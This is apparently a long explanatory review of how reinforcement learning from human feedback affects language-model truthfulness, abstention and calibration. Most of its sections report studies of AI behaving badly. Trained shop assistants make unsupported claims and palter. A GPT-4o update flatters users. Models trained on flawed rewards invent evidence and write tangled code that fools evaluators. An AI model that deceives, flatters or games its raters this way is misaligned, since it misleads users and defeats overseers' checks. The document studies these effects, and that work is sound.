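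Questions with fewer possible answers need a larger penalty for wrong answers to stop blind guessing. A coin toss answers the yes-or-no question about clarithromycin correctly half the time, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining if the penalty is below 1. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining better.

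A single penalty also treats a false warning and a false reassurance as equally bad, although only the false reassurance could lead a patient to take both drugs. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary with the user and the application. They propose stating the required confidence and the penalty in each test question, as some human exams do, so that one model can learn to adjust how readily it answers.

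### Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By the rule above, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident.

They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and the model becomes less likely to abstain; if wrong answers outnumber right ones, the reverse happens. The training therefore applies the 50% threshold without asking the model how confident it is.

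The table gives results for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

| Training added to the released model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

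TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. That is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Without retrieved documents, the models left far more questions unanswered. Averaged over four sets of questions, the Llama model abstained on 48.5% and a similar-sized Qwen model on 68.5%. Their shares of right answers were 1 and 4 percentage points lower, respectively, than those of the released models. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

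Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two at 1 and −1. If abstaining earns a, guessing pays when confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to guess | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% left another 9.7% of questions unanswered and lowered the share answered correctly by 6.1 percentage points. The model would therefore have been right on about 63% of those extra unanswered questions, which is between the two thresholds, as expected under the rule. The same calculation for the step from 25% to 50% gives only 13%, so at the lowest threshold the model was answering many questions it had little chance of getting right. These are rough comparisons between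 separate training runs.

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably prefer the last row. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing the abstention reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

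Training can also push a model into abstaining on almost everything. If most of its early attempts are wrong, most groups of answers reinforce abstention, and once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all score the same and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". Its method first trains the model to explore what it can answer, and only later adjusts its decisions about when to abstain.

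*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer, so under the simple rule a guess would never have a higher expected reward than abstaining. The KL penalty keeps the model from always abstaining. At the optimum, training multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so a model that usually answers a question correctly will continue to do so. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, still left 55.2% of one set of factual questions unanswered.

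### What training does to confidence

The guessing rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy. Reinforcement learning can make that estimate less reliable, as OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed for GPT-4's multiple-choice answers.

Some loss of calibration is likely even with perfect raters. Pretraining rewards a model for matching probabilities to frequencies, so a model that is 70% sure of "yes" should give "yes" a probability of 70%. If it answered at random in those proportions, it would be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Always answering "yes" would be right 70% of the time, so a reward for right answers pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%. The model is then still right only 70% of the time, but it gives its answer a probability near 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that calibration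 also suffers because reward models often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only by imitation were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated.

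In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their released chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the words in its answer. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each chat version gave between 560 and 2,061.

The chat versions also gave more right answers with at least 95% confidence, so counting only the additional wrong ones exaggerates the problem. Among all answers at that confidence, 3% to 4% were wrong for the base models and 11% to 26% for the chat versions. A well-calibrated model would get at most 5% wrong.

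Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' parameters, but their figures for three models suggest a larger role for the chat format. When they gave the chat versions plain text to complete, as they had the base models, between half and 85% of the increase disappeared. But the chat versions still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

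Asking the same question again doesn't reliably expose these errors. When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a chat version had confidently got wrong, 68% of the errors came back unchanged. They reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO by limiting how far training could widen the gap between the scores of competing answers.

Other methods try to restore calibration or reward it directly. After reinforcement learning had made Qwen3 models overconfident, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained them to imitate their own correct answers. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy was then 3.4 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a version given more reinforcement learning.

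Wei and colleagues contrast their method with several, including one that Mehul Damani and colleagues presented in 2026, in which the model attaches a confidence figure to each answer. A standard way to reward an accurate figure is to subtract a penalty of (s − y)², where s is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

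(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the penalty is smallest when s equals p. This penalty therefore doesn't reward the model for exaggerating or understating its confidence.

Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still give false answers, however well calibrated it is. But if the model states its confidence, each user can decide how much confidence to require before relying on an answer. A patient who sees "yes, 70% confident" can decide to ask a pharmacist. This works only if people read the number and act on it.

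### When the rater doesn't know the answer

All of these rewards require someone to know which answers are right. RLHF instead relies on human approval, which Schulman described as "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also argued that rankings give a model too little information to learn when a guess is worth the risk.

Raters who like assertive answers can reverse the intended reward. Suppose raters compare the false answer about clarithromycin with "I don't know". By the earlier estimate, 20% notice the error and choose the abstention. Suppose 90% of the rest choose the false answer because it addresses the question. Only 28% of all raters then prefer the abstention, and the reward gap is ln(0.28/0.72) = −0.94. The false answer gets the higher reward, so training favours guessing even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. If 90% of raters who miss the error still chose the false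 answer, more than about 44% of raters would have to notice it before abstaining got the higher reward.

Asking raters to label answers as right or wrong, with fixed rewards for each label, removes their dislike of hedging from the calculation but not their ignorance. Suppose a rater marks every true answer right, and the developer sets the penalty at 3 so that the model will guess only above 75% confidence. If the rater catches 20% of false answers and marks the rest right, a false answer earns on average

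0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

Every guess then earns more than an abstention. A penalty of 19 would restore the 75% threshold on this question. On an easy question, where raters catch 97% of errors, the same penalty would make the model abstain unless it was about 95% confident. No single penalty works for both questions, and the developer would need to know how often raters miss the error on each question to set separate penalties.

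Rejecting true answers causes the opposite problem by pushing the model to abstain. With TruthRL's rewards, if a checker accepts fewer than half of the right answers, perhaps because their wording differs from the reference answer, even a model that is always right gets a higher average reward by abstaining. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right.

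A developer can train abstention on questions with known answers and hope the habit carries over to other questions. Wei and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They trained only on CRAG, but their Llama model also gave fewer wrong answers on three other sets of factual questions and a mathematics test. All of these tests had known answers, so they can't show whether a model would abstain appropriately on questions its raters couldn't settle.

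## Measuring the trained model: user approval and accuracy

After reinforcement learning, a developer has to find out whether the model gives correct answers more often than before. A higher preference score doesn't show this, because training optimized for preference directly. The developer needs to ask people similar to the model's users whether they think each answer is correct, and also check it against an answer key or have a specialist with the right sources verify it.

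### Two scores for every answer

The model answers the same questions before and after training. The people who judge the answers don't know which version wrote them and can't see the answer key. The developer sorts the questions beforehand by how hard their answers are to check.

These invented results are for 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions:

| Questions | Version | Judged correct | Actually correct | Wrong answers judged correct |
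|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Before training | 78% | 80% | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Easy | After training | 93.5% | 95% | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Hard | Before training | 60% | 50% | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Hard | After training | 80% | 50% | 380 of 500 (76%) |

Accuracy and approval both rose on the easy questions, but on the hard ones approval rose by 20 percentage points while accuracy did not change. Over all 2,000 questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 72.5%, so a developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that training had worked and that people had noticed the improvement.

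The last column gives the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct. It can rise because wrong answers have become more convincing or because training has removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. The developer should therefore look at the number of accepted errors as well as the rate. Here people accepted 130 more wrong answers to hard questions than before. If training had cut the wrong answers to 300 and people had accepted 228 of them, the rate would have been the same 76%, but users would have formed fewer false beliefs.

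With 1,000 questions in a group, a change in accuracy of less than about 4 percentage points could be due to chance. The developer should also count abstentions separately, since a model can avoid false statements by answering less often.

Comparing the trained model with the base model mixes the effect of imitating good answers with the effect of reinforcement learning, because a base model often doesn't answer the question at all. Measuring the model after each training stage separates the two effects.

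### InstructGPT after each stage

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured InstructGPT's truthfulness in two ways. They recorded how often contractors found made-up information in its answers to customers' closed-domain tasks. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had people judge whether its answers were truthful and informative.

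GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its closed-domain answers and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page that accompanied the research, also has figures for the model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
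| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT's rate of invented information is 17.2% on the page and 21% in the paper. By either figure, the model trained only on demonstrations invented information less than half as often. Training on demonstrations accounted for all of the improvement over GPT-3 on this measure, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. On TruthfulQA, training on demonstrations slightly lowered the score, and reinforcement learning then doubled it.

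The closed-domain result doesn't fit the view that human feedback removes whatever errors raters can check. The contractors had the source text, yet the errors became more common. They may have noticed invented details and preferred those answers anyway, since their instructions for the training comparisons put helpfulness first. Answers may also have grown longer, leaving more room for invention. These explanations can't be distinguished using OpenAI's figures.

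Ouyang and colleagues call the TruthfulQA gains "small but significant" in one passage, and report in another that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When they left out questions that TruthfulQA's creators had selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, the gains shrank by a couple of percentage points but remained. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, whereas GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

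The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Yet raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. The largest InstructGPT did better on TruthfulQA than the largest GPT-3, and raters preferred its answers 85% of the time.

Even the largest version made errors that any rater could have caught. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to reject them. The model also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. They thought this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

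### An experiment with the opposite result

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that training on human feedback made models less truthful. They first trained four open models to imitate the preferred answers in a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons, then trained one copy of each with PPO and another with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, and most of the drop came from the imitation stage.

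The 25% is probably a relative change. Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement on a test of ethical judgement, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a drop of 31% relative to the starting rate. Calculated the same way, a 25% fall would take a model from 28% to 21%, or 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues describe the decrease as slight in the caption to their chart.

The two experiments share a test but differ in almost everything else:

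| | Ouyang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion parameters | Pythia and Llama, 1.4 to 7 billion |
| Answers the models imitated | Written by contractors | Written by a language model and preferred by raters |
| Source of the questions | Mostly customers' requests | Conversations meant to test helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Form of TruthfulQA | People judge a free answer | The model picks one of four or five options |
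| TruthfulQA after all stages | Better, except for the smallest model | Worse |

The test format could explain much of the disagreement. A model can avoid a misconception by hedging or declining to comment when it writes freely, but not when it has to pick an option. Random guessing would also score between 20% and 25%, so a small model that starts not far above that has little accuracy to lose. A modest change in how it handles multiple-choice questions could then look like a change in truthfulness.

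The imitated text also differed. The preferred answer in a comparison is only the better of two, so it may still contain errors that the model learns to reproduce. Li and colleagues give this explanation for toxic language, which they could measure. About 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so imitation taught the model some toxicity and training on the comparisons then reduced it.

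Model size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since Li and colleagues tested models no larger than 7 billion parameters, and an InstructGPT model with 6 billion became more truthful. Reward model quality doesn't obviously explain it either. Li and colleagues' reward model predicted raters' choices 69% of the time on comparisons it hadn't seen, and OpenAI's did so about 70% of the time for contractors whose choices it hadn't trained on.

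Imitation lowered the TruthfulQA score in both experiments, though only slightly at OpenAI. The reinforcement learning that followed had a different effect in each. Lin, Gao and colleagues also found in *FLAME* (2024) that the usual training sequence often produced more false facts. They traced errors to both stages, particularly to training on knowledge that was new to the model, which fits Kang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar questions.

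### Errors by difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by difficulty, which neither of the experiments above did. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score between 0 and 100, the estimated percentage of people who would get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, while naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a small Spanish town, scored 93.

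"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" sorts answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning replies that don't answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than base models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Avoidance didn't rise reliably with difficulty, so the models kept answering as their errors became more frequent.

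Training also failed to make the models reliable on easy questions. GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest ones. A user who saw a model solve a hard problem therefore could not assume that it would solve an easy one.

The loss of avoidance was less bad than it sounds, because very few of the lost replies were a considered "I don't know". A base model asked for a city may continue the text with something that isn't an answer, and Zhou and colleagues count this as avoidance. When training teaches the model to answer, some of those replies become right answers and others become wrong ones. The trained models' remaining avoidant replies were more often a useful "I don't know" than the base models' were.

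The comparison doesn't isolate human feedback either. The LLaMA chat models had gone through RLHF, but their BLOOM counterparts had only learned to imitate examples of many tasks. Each pair of LLaMA or BLOOM models shared its pretraining, so comparing the two models in a pair shows the combined effect of everything done after pretraining.

In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters of the proposed word with those supplied. Elsewhere, people accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognised as hard. Most participants weren't experts, so the results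 describe ordinary users better than specialists.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and the newest model it included was a 2023 version of GPT-4. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed on easy questions or answered questions beyond their ability. They describe the examples as anecdotal, and those models are now two years old.

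More recent models do much better on exam-style questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports accuracy close to the maximum on both published questions and new ones written by experts. The remaining errors clustered in questions that required probabilistic reasoning or concerned science that was still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families often gave the same wrong answer, so comparing two models would often have failed to reveal the error.

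### Satisfaction and false claims rising together

Two linked papers from 2025 measured approval and truth on the same task. The first, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trained assistants for an imaginary online shop. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only prices and had to ask about features. A customer who needed an 8K television, for example, could not check the assistant's claim before buying.

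The second paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the training had done. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers varied what the assistant's table contained about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

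| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across all three conditions, which were equally common, the share of answers that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. A test that included only products with the right feature, as in the first row, would have shown an improvement.

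When the researchers asked the model directly whether a product had the feature, its replies suggested that it could still tell, and that training had damaged its honesty more than its knowledge. This conclusion depends on using the probability the model gives to a one-digit reply as a measure of its belief, which the researchers acknowledge is imperfect.

Satisfaction rose over the same period. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language tracked also became more common. Unsupported claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) rose by 57.8%. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a particular filter. The trained model recommended the cheapest machine as one that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price, although the table didn't specify its filter.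 The untrained model had correctly named the two machines with the required filter.

Most of the people in this experiment were simulated. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customers and supplied the 10,000 comparisons used for training. Liang and colleagues don't state outright who gave the satisfaction ratings, but the same kind of simulated evaluator probably did. Another model, o3-mini, identified the misleading language. Its labels matched the majority judgment of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, although the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training rewards a satisfied customer who can't check the facts, but not how often real raters would reward the same claims.

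Liang and colleagues tested two of the trained models on 200 real people. One model had learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen whether the purchase worked out. Participants talked to one of the models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

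| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the participant, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically equal but very slightly favored the worse model, so a developer who relied on them might have chosen it. The value in the third row is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing, so participants who followed the first model's advice did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with answers prepared in advance, but the difference between the models was large.

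A user who acts on an answer about a shop can see the outcome within minutes. But a patient who takes clarithromycin with simvastatin may develop muscle pain weeks later and never connect it with the answer, so a second rating would often be no better informed than the first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval conflicted with other evidence when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

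The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when it could measure them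 only roughly.

The episode is good evidence that a large developer can use user approval to both train and test a model, and so miss a fault that users' approval hides. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because OpenAI didn't publish counts of false statements before and after the update, and much of the behaviour it described, such as encouraging anger, doesn't involve factual claims. Since several changes were released together, the episode also doesn't show how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up data.

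### Higher ratings for less accurate conversations

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues include both of the scores a developer needs, because the researchers collected participants' ratings and also had a language model with web access check the claims in each conversation. In their first experiment, they used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed:

| | Arguing for the conspiracy theory | Arguing against it |
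|---|---|---|
| How much new information it gave, from 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Claims that were clearly false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Average change in belief, on a 100-point scale | +13.6 | −12.1 |

Participants rated the less accurate conversations higher on both counts. They judged the two versions about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the version that promoted the theory. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the gap in accuracy was wider (22.8% of claims were false, against 4.5%), and participants again rated the version that promoted the theory higher. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the ratings from all four experiments combined. It conflicts with the abstract and with the figures for the individual experiments, and may be an error.

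The results from Costello and colleagues show that users' ratings can't serve as a test of truthfulness on subjects like these. They don't show what RLHF teaches, because the researchers told the models which side to argue.

Checking individual claims can miss a false conclusion. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, and the share of clearly false claims from the promoter fell to 5.9%. The promoter still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Scoring each sentence separately against an answer key would pass most of such a conversation, so the scorer also has to check whether the conclusion is true.

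### What current scores measure

A model can score almost perfectly on exam questions, such as those in medical genetics, and still give unreliable answers to everyday questions. For example, the opening hours of a polling station are easy to check on an official website, but they vary from place to place and can change between elections. A rater who correctly approved an answer in 2024 may have helped train a model to give a wrong answer in 2026.

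Scores for current models also don't isolate the effect of RLHF. On Anthropic's closed-book test, for example, Claude Opus 5 had both a higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, but those figures don't show whether human feedback caused either change. Models can also differ in their pretraining, their size and whether they can search, and developers now commonly combine human preferences with other rewards. Isolating the effect would require training two versions of the same model, identically except that only one receives human feedback, and measuring user approval and accuracy for each version's answers to questions that people find hard to check.

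## A disputed experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

One published experiment comes close to that comparison, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge answers that models gave before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy hardly changed after training, but people approved more of the answers overall and a much larger share of the wrong ones. In 2026, three researchers who had hoped to build on the study reported faults in its training code that could explain much of the result.

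### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. One came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. People working without a time limit had already settled the right answers. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice.

The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem has about 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check whether its output is right. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

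The starting models were Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, each with about 7 billion parameters and some training in imitating good examples. Wen and colleagues then applied PPO with one of three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 human judgements of whether an argued answer was right.
- For questions, a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one.
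- For programs, a fixed rule that gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The fixed rule was meant to imitate hurried programmers. In a pilot, people checking programs wrote an average of only 2.4 tests each, all simple ones. The rule's verdicts, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. A program's correctness predicted people's verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

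Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers rejected applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with access to the full passage, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

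### What the evaluators approved

Evaluators gave their confidence that each answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. "Not sure" therefore counted as a rejection. The sample held 250 questions for each task, with these results before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
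| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model answered incorrectly. The two question-answering runs therefore have different starting rates, even though they started from the same model. This method also rules out one explanation for the rise, that training removed the easy errors and left the subtle ones.

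With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, the first two columns of results imply that approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 percentage points while approval of right answers fell by about 10. Training had therefore made it harder for evaluators to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more trusting.

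Each false approval rate is based on roughly 100 questions, so the rises have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the rises. The evaluators also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

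### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The trained model also chose real quotations more skilfully. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. Both the starting model and the trained model wrongly chose aliens and supported their answer with quotations from the story. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's quotation didn't show that the Belphins weren't robots, but an evaluator of the trained model's answer thought that answer gave the evidence needed. Checking that the quotations were genuine would not have exposed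 the error.

The starting model often began by defending one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to notice. The trained model argued consistently for the answer it chose, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

On the programming task, evaluators usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one pair, the starting model's program was better, passing 58.1% of the benchmark's tests compared with 32.6% for the trained model's. The evaluator still caught the error in the starting model's program, because the code was clearly laid out and visibly failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program was so tangled that the evaluator resorted to writing tests, and it passed all three. On average, the trained model's wrong programs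 had a more complex structure and fewer separate, named parts. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The reward probably explains much of this. It depended on two easy tests, and the evaluators also relied on a few easy tests, so a program that earned the reward would often satisfy the evaluators too.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and the same method scored 99.3% at catching that code (chance is 50%). On the model in Wen and colleagues' study, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a model can write a faulty program without representing it as faulty, which would leave the detector nothing to find. The word "mislead" in the study's title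 describes the effect on the evaluators, and the experiment doesn't show that the model believed anything different from what it wrote.

### A control rewarded for being right

Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correctness. The question-answering model had to choose the right answer, and the programming model's code had to pass every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

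Accuracy rose. Approval rose slightly on one task and fell on the other, and false approval increased much less than in the main runs. Training did not reward the question-answering model for improving its arguments, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "not sure". When judging programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

The control is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the rise in false approval, since reinforcement learning by itself did not have the same effect. It also shows that the training code could make a model more accurate with a suitable reward. But it does not show how closely the flawed rewards resemble those that developers use.

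### Passages that the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first ran the original code for the questions with the general reward model. As before, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

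The cause seemed to be that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle the answer unambiguously, and it rated about 86% to 88% of the passages as insufficient. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 90% of the questions when given the full passage, so it was a reasonable though imperfect judge.

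The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options and the model's argued answer but no part of the passage. It could therefore distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and right answers from wrong ones, only by how plausible they sounded. The average reward gap between true and false answers would have been close to zero, so training could mainly improve the style of the argument. Lang and colleagues' theory of raters who see only part of what happened predicts much the same result.

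Chandna and colleagues consider the missing text two major bugs and object that the original study mentioned neither. A table in that study's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what was missing.

The programming runs had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

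### The rerun with the full passage

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering run with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't read such long texts, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and arguing afterwards as the original model had.

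Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it went from about 52% to about 50%. Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since an answer that was cut off before naming a choice couldn't count as right. But guessing between two options gives only 50%, so most of the gain above that level must come from better use of the passage.

To find out which change mattered, they ran an ablation, a test that removes one change at a time. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model.

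| Run with the general reward model | Passage in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the language model, absent for the reward model | About 50% |
| Rerun | Complete for both | 72% |
| Ablation | Cut for the language model, absent for the reward model | Little better than guessing |

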